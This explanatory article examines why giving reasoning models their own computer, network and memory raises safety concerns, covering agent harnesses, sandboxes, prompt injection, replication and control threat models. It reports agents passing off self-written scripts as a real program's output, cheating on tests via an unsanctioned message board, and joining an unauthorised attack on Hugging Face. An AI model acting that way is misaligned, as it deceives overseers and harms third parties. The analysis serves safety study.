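# Why giving a reasoning model its own computer raises safety concerns

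## What it means to give a reasoning model its own computer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers or acts. By itself, it takes in text or images and produces text. Since 2025, AI companies have also sold reasoning models together with a computer, real or virtual, on which the model can run any command, store files and, if the operator allows it, use a network. Some safety researchers see this as a step towards AI systems that could do AI research, keep running without permission or resist correction.

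### The agent loop

A model cannot run a program itself. It can only write a request for other software to run one. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain in *From model to agent* that when a model in OpenAI's own system is said to be "using a tool", it has only proposed a step. The harness is the software that does the rest, along with the standing instructions sent to the model. It turns the model into an agent, which acts, sees the result and chooses its next action.

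*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

1. The harness puts together a prompt: standing instructions, a list of tools, notes on permissions and on the current folder, and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes either a message to the user or a command, in this case one that prints the README.
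3. The harness runs the command on the machine.
4. The harness adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which chooses again.

The cycle stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of another command. According to Bolin, one request can lead to hundreds of commands before that happens. Often the user wanted the code that the agent changed along the way, and the closing message is little more than a notice that the work is done.

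This loop does not change the model's weights. The model can use the result of an earlier command only because the harness includes it in the next prompt, so the prompt grows with every step. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When the record gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a procedure OpenAI calls compaction. An agent therefore needs to store today's findings outside the model if it is to use them next week.

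### From text to a command line

The simplest way to use a model is text only. The model answers, and a person decides what to do about the answer.

A developer can instead give the model a fixed list of tools, which are programs or services that do what the model cannot do by writing text. Bolin's sample list has a web search, a weather forecast and a function for updating the agent's plan. Each entry has a name and the inputs it accepts. Anyone who reads the list can tell the limits of what the agent can do. An agent with only these tools cannot send an email, however clever the model is.

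Bolin's list also includes a shell, or command line, which differs from the other entries because its main input can be any command. The agent can use it to run any program on the machine. It can also download a new program, or write one, save it and run it an hour later. Because the agent can extend its abilities during the job, the developer's list no longer defines the limits of what it can do. Xu and colleagues compare the shell with an older OpenAI tool that ran only the programming language Python, whereas the shell can also run programs in Go or Java and start a web server. They name installing software packages as one reason agents need a network.

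The border is less sharp than this makes it sound. A Python-only tool already lets a model write small programs. And a command line on a machine with no network shrinks to the software already on the disk plus whatever the agent can write for itself. But writing for itself can go a long way, and it can go wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave one of OpenAI's agents a task that called for a protein-design program, and the agent could not install or run it. It wrote substitute scripts of its own and then passed off their output as results from the real program, as OpenAI reported in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). (A system card is the document in which a developer sets out a model's tests and safeguards.)

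### The powers that a computer bundles together

"Its own computer" is shorthand for at least six powers, and an operator can grant or withhold each of them.

The first is running code. Operators usually confine it to a sandbox, a virtual computer kept apart from other machines to contain the code's effects. Codex's standing instructions describe the sandbox to the model and tell it when to ask the user before running a command. Bolin explains that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell, and that tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. An agent in a tight sandbox can therefore still act outside it through another tool.

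Codex can restrict which folders the agent can write to, and the operator separately decides whether any files there are kept after the job ends. Notes, saved programs and records that the agent can read again in later jobs make up its memory. In November, Cloudflare (2026), a cloud-computing company, published an experimental example of a harness that adapts Codex's code. The developer installs its conversation history, file store and log of completed steps as separate components.

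Network access worries the people who build these systems more than most of the other powers. Xu and colleagues warn that an unrestricted connection can expose information to outside websites or let the agent touch systems nobody intended it to. OpenAI addresses this by sending all outgoing traffic from the machines it hosts through a checkpoint that compares each destination with an approved list.

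The same checkpoint handles passwords. The model sees only a placeholder, which the checkpoint replaces with the real password when a request goes to an approved site. This protects the password from theft but does little to prevent misuse, since the model can still do whatever the account permits.

An agent's ability to run for a long time depends partly on compaction and partly on recovery from interruptions. In Cloudflare's example, an agent whose machine restarts reuses the recorded results of the steps it finished and can rerun the interrupted ones. An operator who wants shorter runs can set time limits; the shell in Bolin's sample list accepts one for each command.

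The last power, meeting other agents, is the hardest to withhold completely, because agents can meet through anything they share. Sometimes people arrange the meeting, as when Xu and colleagues started a second copy of Codex to investigate an error the first had hit in the compaction system. But two agents that can write to the same folder or edit the same website can also leave each other messages there, whether or not anyone intended it. An operator who decides which files and networks an agent can use therefore partly decides whether it can meet other agents.

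### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, and advertised it as doing complex tasks "using its own computer". The computer was a virtual machine that OpenAI hosted. The agent combined the earlier products Operator, which navigated websites by clicking and typing, and deep research, which compiled long reports from many sources. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists its tools as a visual browser, a text-only browser, a terminal (a command line) and connectors to applications such as Gmail. At launch, some of these tools were much more limited than others.

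| Power | ChatGPT agent at launch |
|---|---|
| Running code | Yes, in the terminal |
| Keeping files | Yes, for the task in hand; ChatGPT's memory was off |
| Reaching a network | Browsers could open most websites; the terminal could only download images and certain datasets |
| Holding passwords | The user took over the browser to log in, and the model did not see what the user typed |
| Running for a long time | Users could pause or stop a task, or schedule a finished one to repeat, say every Monday |
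| Meeting other agents | No feature for it |

OpenAI limited the terminal and memory to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. If the terminal could send data anywhere, the hidden instructions could make the agent send the user's files to the attacker. If memory were on, the attacker could also try to extract what ChatGPT had stored from earlier conversations. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it might revisit both decisions. It seems to have since lifted the limit on memory. The entry for *ChatGPT Agent* in the AI Agent Index, an MIT catalogue of agent products, lists access to past chats and to a store of memories.

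OpenAI tested how well the model resisted such attacks on its own, using pages with planted instructions. The model ignored 99.5% of the instructions with the text browser and 95% with the visual browser. It was worse at resisting attempts to steal data, stopping 78% when the data was already in the conversation and 67% when it would have had to fetch the data. Operator, running on OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3, had scored 80% and 75%. OpenAI built these test sets to be hard, so the figures don't measure how often attacks would succeed in everyday use. They also leave out the effect of the filters, monitors and requests for confirmation that surrounded the model in the product. Still, the model failed to resist a third of the attacks in one test, which is a good reason to build limits into the computer as well as train the model to resist.

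OpenAI also checked whether the agent asked the user before acting. The agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in every case that involved completing a payment.

The rest of the card deals mostly with dangerous abilities. As a precaution, OpenAI applied the safeguards it reserves for "High" biological capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Web access did make a difference in biology. SecureBio picked ten questions that depend on a thorough search of the scientific literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. To test cybersecurity, OpenAI gave the agent a machine with hacking tools and had it attack two simulated networks. It could not complete either attack unaided, or even with a rough plan. Like o3, it succeeded only when OpenAI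 gave it part of the solution as code.

Another set of evaluations measured whether the agent was getting better at building AI. In one, the agent received a copy of OpenAI's code from before one of the company's engineers made a change, along with a description of the change, and edited the files to implement it. The scorer, the automatic check that decides whether a task counts as solved, then ran a set of hidden tests on the result. These tests are small programs that check whether other programs behave as they should, and the attempt counted as a success only if all the tests for the task passed. They were hidden because an agent that can read the tests can write code to fit them.

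A scorer checks only what its designers thought to check, and a browser makes their job harder because an agent that can look up an answer may score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, OpenAI blocked websites where it had previously caught the model cheating. It also had a second model review every attempt for pages that gave away the answer, and it marked suspicious attempts as wrong.

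The agent did no better than o3 on AI research and engineering, either on the hidden-test tasks or on PaperBench, which requires an agent to reproduce published AI research from scratch. OpenAI cautioned that all these results were lower bounds, since a better harness or a longer run might reveal more capability. The engineering and research tests measure skill, although the AI Agent Index lists them under "autonomy". None of them involves an agent that keeps notes from one job to the next or works for days.

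### How common such access is in late 2026

In July 2025, most paying users of ChatGPT agent could send it 40 messages a month, and those on the most expensive plan could send 400. Use of OpenAI's agents has since grown quickly. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in early June 2026, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported near-universal use inside the company in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*. By late August, Codex had about 20 million weekly users, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅. In October, 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a summary of a long feature on Codex, reported more than 40 million users for Codex and its office counterpart, ChatGPT for Work, combined.

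That is roughly one in thirty of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported across all its products in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The counts include both agents that work on the user's own laptop, inside whatever sandbox the harness sets up there, and agents that work on machines in the cloud.

Giving an agent a computer in the cloud is the newer practice. At its developer conference on September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on personal agents that each have their own cloud computer, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*. They arrange meetings and travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI also changed Codex so that tasks keep running in the cloud after the user shuts the laptop, and it released the harness behind Codex and the dots as open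 source, as 凤凰网 noted in *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), so any developer can now build on it.

In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) likened OpenAI's dots to OpenClaw, Grok Bots and Meta's Muse. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* treated Muse as the main rival. Shipper identified their defining feature as the ability to retain context and keep working over time. Fourteen months earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent with its memory switched off.

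## The argument, premise by premise

Each of OpenAI's dots has a computer, a memory and a connection to other systems. Taken one at a time, these are ordinary things for software to have. The safety argument is about what they do together, and it has five premises:

1. A general-purpose computer lets a model gain abilities that its developer neither gave it nor tested it for.
2. The computer lets the model reach other systems and pool results with them.
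3. It lets the model choose what to try next, and so find routes that nobody foresaw.
4. It lets the model keep what it learns, so the agent changes after its developer has tested it.
5. Together, these abilities bring nearer systems that could do AI research, persist without permission or resist correction.

No single author sets out all five premises in this form. They come from people who wrote between 2007 and 2026 for different purposes, and a reader can accept some and reject others. Premises 1 to 4 describe what an agent is able to do, but not its skill or goals, which premise 5 depends on.

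### What each premise means

Premise 1 concerns the gap between the model a developer tests and the agent people use. Suppose a developer finds that a model cannot work out an efficient timetable for a large school. An agent running on that model can download a free program that does it in seconds, so the test result is still true of the model but not of the agent. The new ability need not be dangerous, and the agent can gain only abilities for which a program already exists or the model can write one. A developer could make the premise false by testing the agent on the same kind of machine and network that customers will give it, with time to download or write the programs it needs. This is difficult to do thoroughly because people keep publishing new software after the tests end.

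Premise 2 claims both that an agent can reach other systems and that agents can pool what they find. The first can be true without the second, as when an agent only looks up a weather forecast. Agents pool their findings when they combine them so that each can do something it could not have done alone. Copies of one model may gain little from this, because they tend to share the same blind spots. But a hundred copies can try a hundred different things, and if one succeeds, the rest can use what it found. The agents don't need a common goal to do this. If an operator cuts the network, premise 2 becomes false, and the part of premise 1 that depends on downloads no longer holds.

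The model can make the choices described in premise 3 because it runs in an agent loop. A chess program also chooses, from a fixed set of legal moves, and sometimes surprises the people who built it. A general-purpose computer gives the model far more possible actions and a quick way to find out which of them work. The user still sets the goal and may welcome an unforeseen route to it, such as a faster algorithm. Even if the other premises were true, this one would be false if agents with this freedom kept to the obvious methods, or repeated themselves without making progress once those had failed.

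In premise 4, the agent changes while the model stays the same. Notes and saved programs pile up, and after a month the agent may behave quite differently from the one the developer tested. It may also behave worse, since an agent that writes down a wrong conclusion can keep acting on it for weeks. This is the easiest premise for an operator to make false, by wiping the disk after every job. The agent could still install tools, contact other systems and search freely within a job. And because some jobs now last for days, many notes and programs can build up before the wipe.

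Premise 5 could be false even if the other four are true. An agent that does AI research needs research skill, which access to a computer does not supply. An agent that persists without permission needs somewhere to run, and its computer usually does not hold the model. The weights sit on the developer's servers, so an agent that copied every file on its machine would still leave its model behind. Models with published weights are an exception, since anyone can download and run them. An agent that resists correction needs a reason to resist, either a goal of its own or a task that correction would interrupt.

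These outcomes could also happen in other ways. A company could build an automated researcher from a fixed list of tools, and a thief could steal a model's weights and run them without an agent's help. Refuting premise 2, for example, would therefore weaken this argument without showing that the outcomes are unlikely.

### Three senses of "precursor"

Researchers sometimes state premise 5 by calling the earlier abilities "precursors" of more dangerous ones. This can mean that the earlier abilities are a necessary part of the later ones, lead to them, or are a warning sign of them, and each meaning requires different evidence.

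A necessary component is something the dangerous system needs. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) adapts the idea from the diagrams nuclear engineers use to trace how accidents unfold. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They define a precursory capability as a simpler skill that an action requires. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to know how to pick locks, which takes good hand-eye coordination, and before that must be able to see or feel the vault. They note that a great many actions need hand-eye coordination, while knowing how to pick locks makes only a few possible. Finding that someone has a strictly necessary skill can therefore reveal little about theft.

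A causal route makes the dangerous system more likely. Oxygen is necessary for every house fire, but an investigator looking for the cause checks the wiring. Pistillo and Stix want their precursors to be causal as well, with each skill leading to the next on the way to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without safeguards.

A warning sign is evidence that a danger is closer, whether or not it contributes to the danger, as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, uses the term in this sense. It separates indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying if anyone saw them, from indications, which are documented cases. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied this scheme to several incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents acted against real systems without authorisation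 during tests. It rated them 2 on a scale from 0, normal operation, to 5, where control has fundamentally failed. A warning sign can even delay the danger. After the most serious of these incidents, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

Three cases show how far apart the senses are.

| Case | Necessary component? | Causal route? | Warning sign? |
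|---|---|---|---|
| Offline machine, wiped after each task | Nearly, for AI research | Weak | Only through what the agent attempts |
| Networked machine with lasting storage | Nearly, for AI research; yes, for persisting without permission | Stronger, given enough skill | Only through what the agent attempts |
| Student with a laptop | Nearly, for a career in AI research | Yes, to that career | No |

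The offline machine lets an agent write and run programs, as AI researchers do all day. The premise includes "nearly" because a person could run the experiments and type the results back in. The machine is a weak route to anything worse, since the wipe destroys whatever the agent has built. Containment is imperfect, though, because the operator takes the finished work away and may run it elsewhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also points out that even a sandboxed system can act on the world through the people who deal with it.

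If the machine has a network connection and lasting storage, premises 1 to 4 can all hold at once. Access to such a machine is now too common to be a warning sign by itself. It would be a warning sign if an agent used the machine to look for its own weights, or if it tried to break out of the offline machine and failed.

Premises 1 to 4 are all true of the student as well, which makes it hard to argue that they are alarming in themselves. She installs programs, writes to friends, tries what she likes and keeps her notes. Her laptop may well lead to a job in AI research, which people generally welcome. A defender of premise 5 therefore has to identify a relevant difference between the agent and the student. Bengio and colleagues suggest two. An AI system can run as many copies of itself as there are computers to hold them, and nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to rule out unwanted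 behaviour. A sceptic can answer that both concerns are about the model and would remain if it had no computer. That seems right, and it means that the computer matters to the argument only in combination with a capable model whose aims are uncertain.

### How the argument developed

The premise about aims is the oldest. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

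The argument assumes only a system that takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version, uses the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it acts to prevent that. Extra energy, matter and computing time would help it play, as they would help with almost any goal, so it tries to get them, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts in the process. It also tries to rewrite itself, because a better algorithm would improve every later game. Omohundro doubted that barriers would prevent this self-modification for long, because an intelligent system would treat a barrier as one more problem to solve. For instance, it might build a second agent to carry out the computations it could not do itself.

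In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence, arguing that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. He also argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a more intelligent system need not have better goals. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, took Omohundro to be describing existing AI as goal-seekers for whom the end always justifies the means, and treated the danger as fantasy. Whether the argument applies to real systems depends largely on whether they choose their actions the way Omohundro assumed. A language model that answers one question and stops fits his description badly, though an agent told to keep working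 until every test passes fits it somewhat better.

In 2023 ARC Evals, an AI evaluation organisation now called METR, measured models' abilities rather than their aims. According to METR (2024), it coined the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a cluster of skills: acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and coping with new obstacles. Its researchers built four simple agents from language models and tools, and tested them on twelve tasks that a system with these skills would need to manage. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers' concern was close to premises 1 and 4. Once a system can gather resources and adapt, testers may find it much harder to say what it will never be able to do.

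The same abilities appeared in an international statement the following year. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings, brought Western and Chinese scientists together in Beijing. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people have explicitly agreed to it and take part. This covers building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, so an AI that could do AI research unaided would cross the line. The red line on seeking power restricts actions rather than abilities, saying that no system should take actions that unduly increase its influence.

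The difference affects how agents with computers can be checked. The rule on copying forbids an ability, so an agent could break it without copying anything, and a developer would have to test for that ability in advance. The rule on power forbids conduct, which an operator can only watch for. A later IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their governments that a system will not cross such lines.

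None of these texts is specifically about computer use. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it central in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), though mainly because he thought the lack of it limited AI's commercial value. He compared ChatGPT to a person in a sealed box whom you can only text. To become "drop-in remote workers", he thought, models had to absorb a company's background knowledge as a new employee does, work on a problem for the equivalent of months, and use a computer as a person would. He expected computer use to be the most straightforward of the three.

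Aschenbrenner then extended the argument to automating AI research, since the whole job happens on a computer. A researcher reads papers, thinks of an idea, runs an experiment, interprets the result and starts again. Millions of copies of an automated researcher might fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He considered several things that could slow this down, including a shortage of computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and judged that none would definitively do so.

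This is premise 5 in the causal sense, at least for AI research. However, the research skill in his forecast comes from extending the trend in model ability to 2027, not from access to a computer, and he said the error bars were large. Thirteen months after he wrote, ChatGPT agent had a computer but did no better than o3 on OpenAI's tests of AI research.

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues combined access and aims in one account of the risk. They treat agency as its source and say the degree of agency depends on a system's intelligence (which includes knowledge and reasoning), its goal-directedness, and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, however intelligent, has no affordances. A computer adds to a model's affordances, and an internet connection adds a great deal more. They argue that internet access allows a wide range of actions,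 since the head of an organisation could now do the entire job remotely.

The example of the locked-in patient suggests that the factors work more like a product than a sum, because if one is zero, so is the result. If so, the same computer makes a bigger difference to a stronger model, and the harmlessness of agents in 2023 is little evidence that those of 2026 are harmless. Developers could also adjust the factors, and Bengio and colleagues mention narrowing what a system knows, limiting what it can do and shortening the period over which it can plan. Their own proposal is a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

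They think precaution is justified because the harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They do not claim that catastrophe is probable. A reader who wants a probability before acting could accept their whole analysis of agency without accepting the conclusion.

### Who holds the argument in 2026

METR now holds a narrow version of this argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of a rogue deployment, meaning copies of a model running on machines and for purposes that its operators have not authorised, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. According to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a tester spent three weeks at Anthropic as part of this work, with orders to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to start such a deployment without getting caught. The argument is stronger inside AI companies, because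 an agent working at the company that built it is likely to be much closer to its own weights than a customer's agent is.

The broadest version of the argument depends least on the model having a computer. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that a model's drive comes from training. Longer tasks require more initiative, so training models to finish them makes the models behave less like tools. On this view, withholding a computer limits what a model can do for now but doesn't stop training from producing that drive.

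Others base their case on events in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The figures are from Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, another of the three, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. 80,000 Hours goes further, saying that loss of control over powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. It has ranked this the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so the attack confirmed a view it already held. It acknowledges that the agents did no major damage.

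Support has spread to people who build the systems. According to 80,000 Hours, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter on July 28 asking the US government for the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever and Shane Legg. The letter concerns automated AI research, so signing it does not show what someone thinks about agents that persist or resist. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI outright.

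In IST's more restrained reading, the agents concentrated on finishing the task, or on appearing to finish it, and pursued no broader goal. An agent can be dangerous without a broader goal. Omohundro's chess robot has none, yet it takes other people's resources for the sake of chess. But an agent breaking into a server to pass a test isn't evidence of whether it would keep running after the test ended, and premise 5 needs evidence on that too. IST also found the same three conditions behind every incident it reviewed: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents could reach the internet. Operators can change all three without changing the model.

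## Acquiring and making tools

An agent can acquire an ability in several ways, but only some of them support premise 1, which concerns abilities the developer neither supplied nor tested.

Suppose a user gives an agent a folder of 300 photographed receipts and asks how much they spent on travel. If the developer has provided a program that reads text from images, the agent can use it. Otherwise, the agent can install one from a public collection if it has network access and permission. It can also write a new program, such as one that sorts the amounts by merchant and adds them up. If its storage persists after the job, it can save that program and run it on next month's receipts.

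Using a supplied tool doesn't support premise 1, because the developer chose the tool and could have tested the agent with it. If the agent installs tools, it is limited to what other people have published. It can write its own tools without a network, but only if the model is good enough at programming. Saving a tool doesn't extend what the agent can do in the current job, but it lets the agent start the next one with more than the developer tested, which connects premise 1 to premise 4.

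*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between agents with a fixed, hand-picked toolkit and agents that choose from a growing pool of tools, repair the ones that fail and create new ones.

### What a bare computer adds

In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains from a computer with almost nothing on it. They gave seven models the same questions under two conditions. In one, the model answered directly in text. In the other, it worked in a sandbox with the programming language Python, a few scientific libraries (collections of ready-made code) and an internet connection. The harness gave the model a command line, a file editor and a command for declaring the task finished. After at most 100 turns, the harness read the model's answer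 from a file.

The questions covered competition mathematics, undergraduate physics, chemistry, medicine, long documents, and instructions with awkward constraints. None of them asked for software. To keep the models from finding the answers online, the researchers reworded the problems and manually reviewed a sample of the runs.

This table gives the change in each model's score, in percentage points, when it had the computer.

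| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
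| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion parameters | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Scores rose in 34 of the 42 comparisons. In mathematics, GPT-5 went from 87.8% to 97.9%, and Qwen3-Coder, a model specialised for programming, went from 26.0% to 41.5%.

The smallest model, the Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters (another word for weights), accounts for half of the eight losses. Its mathematics score fell from 46.0% to 32.5%. It took an average of 23.7 turns per task, nearly twice as many as the other models, but ran a substantial calculation in only 2.9% of its turns, compared with 12.5% for the others. Cheng and colleagues describe it as wandering. A computer seems to help only models that already have some idea of how to use it.

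The results in medicine are harder to explain because strong models also did worse. GPT-5's score fell from 55.8% to 49.0%. The models spent the fewest turns on these questions, and the researchers suspect that they used the computer too little. The standing instructions may also have hurt, since they required the model to write and run code instead of just thinking about the answer, which is a poor fit for a question about a diagnosis.

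Much of the improvement appears to have come from small programs that the models wrote. In mathematics, the stronger models ran calculations in 43.4% of their turns. One instruction task was to write three sentences about medieval history that had the same number of characters and no words in common. The model wrote a program to count characters and find repeated words. Its first three sentences had 90, 95 and 91 characters, and two of them contained "the". It then wrote another program that tried combinations of sentence templates and found 363 sets that met the rules.

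Downloads may have contributed less. The models fetched outside resources most often in chemistry, in 18.4% of turns, but the three models that already scored highest in chemistry gained at most 1.1 points. The count also includes both installing programs and looking things up on websites, so it doesn't measure how often the models acquired a tool.

Operators have a commercial reason as well as a technical one to supply a computer, because it can save money by reducing the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a model uses. Qwen3-Coder needed about 103,000 tokens to answer a question about long documents when they were in its prompt, but about 13,000 when it could search them as files. Most other tasks took more tokens with the computer, but over the whole set, the four models in this comparison used between half and five-sixths as many tokens as they did without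 it.

### The chemistry run

In one of the chemistry tasks, a stronger model acquired an ability step by step. It had to predict the properties of molecules from their names alone. A systematic chemical name encodes how the atoms join, but software that calculates properties usually needs the structure in a machine-readable format. The sandbox had no program for converting names into that format.

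1. On turn 1, the model installed RDKit, a chemistry library. It would not load, because it clashed with the version of another library on the machine.
2. On turn 8, the model installed Java, which is needed to run programs written in the language of that name.
3. On turn 12, it looked up the latest version of OPSIN, a name-to-structure converter that runs on Java.
4. On turn 14, it installed OPSIN.
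5. On turn 18, it ran OPSIN on the names and got back the structures as lines of text.

The model chose Java and OPSIN without anyone mentioning them, but the idea of installing software came from its standing instructions, which invited it to install packages and be creative. The published steps stop at the structures, so they are evidence that the model obtained a working converter but don't show whether it answered the question correctly.

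Although RDKit failed to install at the start, the agent found another way to process chemical structures within 18 turns. An operator who knew that RDKit didn't work on this machine could have concluded that the agent couldn't process them at all. To rule out an ability by checking for tools, an operator would have to think of every program that could provide it, including ones that require another program first.

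### Training a weak model to use a computer

Cheng and colleagues fixed the small Qwen3 model's trouble with the computer through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded attempts. The tasks were questions about encyclopaedia entries, fiction, news, exam material and other general texts. The researchers stored the texts as files in the sandbox, often among irrelevant ones, so the model had to find what it needed. They didn't use any of the test questions for training.

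A second copy of the model trained on the same material without a computer. Comparing the two separates the effect of the texts from that of practising in the sandbox.

| Training | Score with the computer | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| General texts, no computer | 33.1% | 48.5% |
| General texts, inside the computer | 53.3% | 51.0% |

Practice inside the computer raised the model's score when using the computer by 20.8 points, while training on the same texts without that practice raised it by 0.6. The model that practiced also stopped exploring aimlessly, and its average task took 7.0 turns instead of 23.7.

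The rise from 46.0% to 51.0% without the computer is more surprising, since the model couldn't run programs. The researchers think it carried over habits from the sandbox, where each command gets a response, so a model learns to work in steps and check them. After training, its text answers contained many more self-checking phrases, such as "let's verify".

Qwen3-Coder, which could already use a computer, gained only 1.2 points in mathematics from similar training. It gained 12.2 points on long documents and lost 2.3 points on following instructions. The large effect may therefore be limited to models that perform poorly before the training.

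Even so, it complicates any test of premise 1. A developer could have correctly found in January that a computer made this model worse at mathematics. But the model's weights are public, and 150 steps of training on unrelated material were enough to reverse that result.

### Writing tools and keeping them

Converting a chemical name required an existing program, but an agent that writes and keeps its own tools can in principle build a toolkit that nobody else has.

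*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It used OpenAI's model GPT-4 to control a character in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft objects from them. The agent worked in a cycle and controlled the character by writing short programs.

1. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to what the character was carrying, what was nearby, and what it had managed or failed to do before.
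2. The harness looked up the five saved programs whose descriptions best matched the task. GPT-4 then wrote a new program, which could call the old ones.
3. The harness ran the program in the game and returned any errors or messages, for example that the character needed two more planks.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the character had completed the task. If not, it suggested a correction, and GPT-4 tried again, for up to four rounds.
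5. If the task was complete, the harness saved the program with a description, and the cycle began again.

Voyager stored the skills it learned as programs in a library, while GPT-4's weights stayed the same. New programs could use earlier ones, so the programs could become more complex over time.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, about 3.3 times as many as the rival agents that the researchers had adapted to the game. It made wooden and stone tools about as quickly without the library as with it. Only the version with the library made diamond tools, which require a longer chain of steps, and it succeeded in one run out of three.

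Wang and colleagues then put the character in a new world with an empty inventory and set four tasks it had never attempted, such as making a compass. With the library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 attempts and needed 26 to 36 rounds on average, so the saved programs mostly made it faster on these tasks.

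The programs in Voyager's library helped a different agent more. AutoGPT, a popular program for running GPT-4 in a loop, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four when given the library. With only three attempts per task, the exact success rates are unreliable, but anyone who had tested AutoGPT beforehand would have concluded that it could not make any of these objects. Its abilities changed because it received a folder of programs that another agent had written.

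The quality of the library depended on the check at step 4. When the researchers removed the check, the number of items that Voyager found fell by 73%. The check also made mistakes, and once did not accept spider string as proof that the character had beaten a spider. It tested only whether a program had worked, which was enough in a game where no program could hurt anyone.

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests tool making on real software, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and must change the code to fix it.

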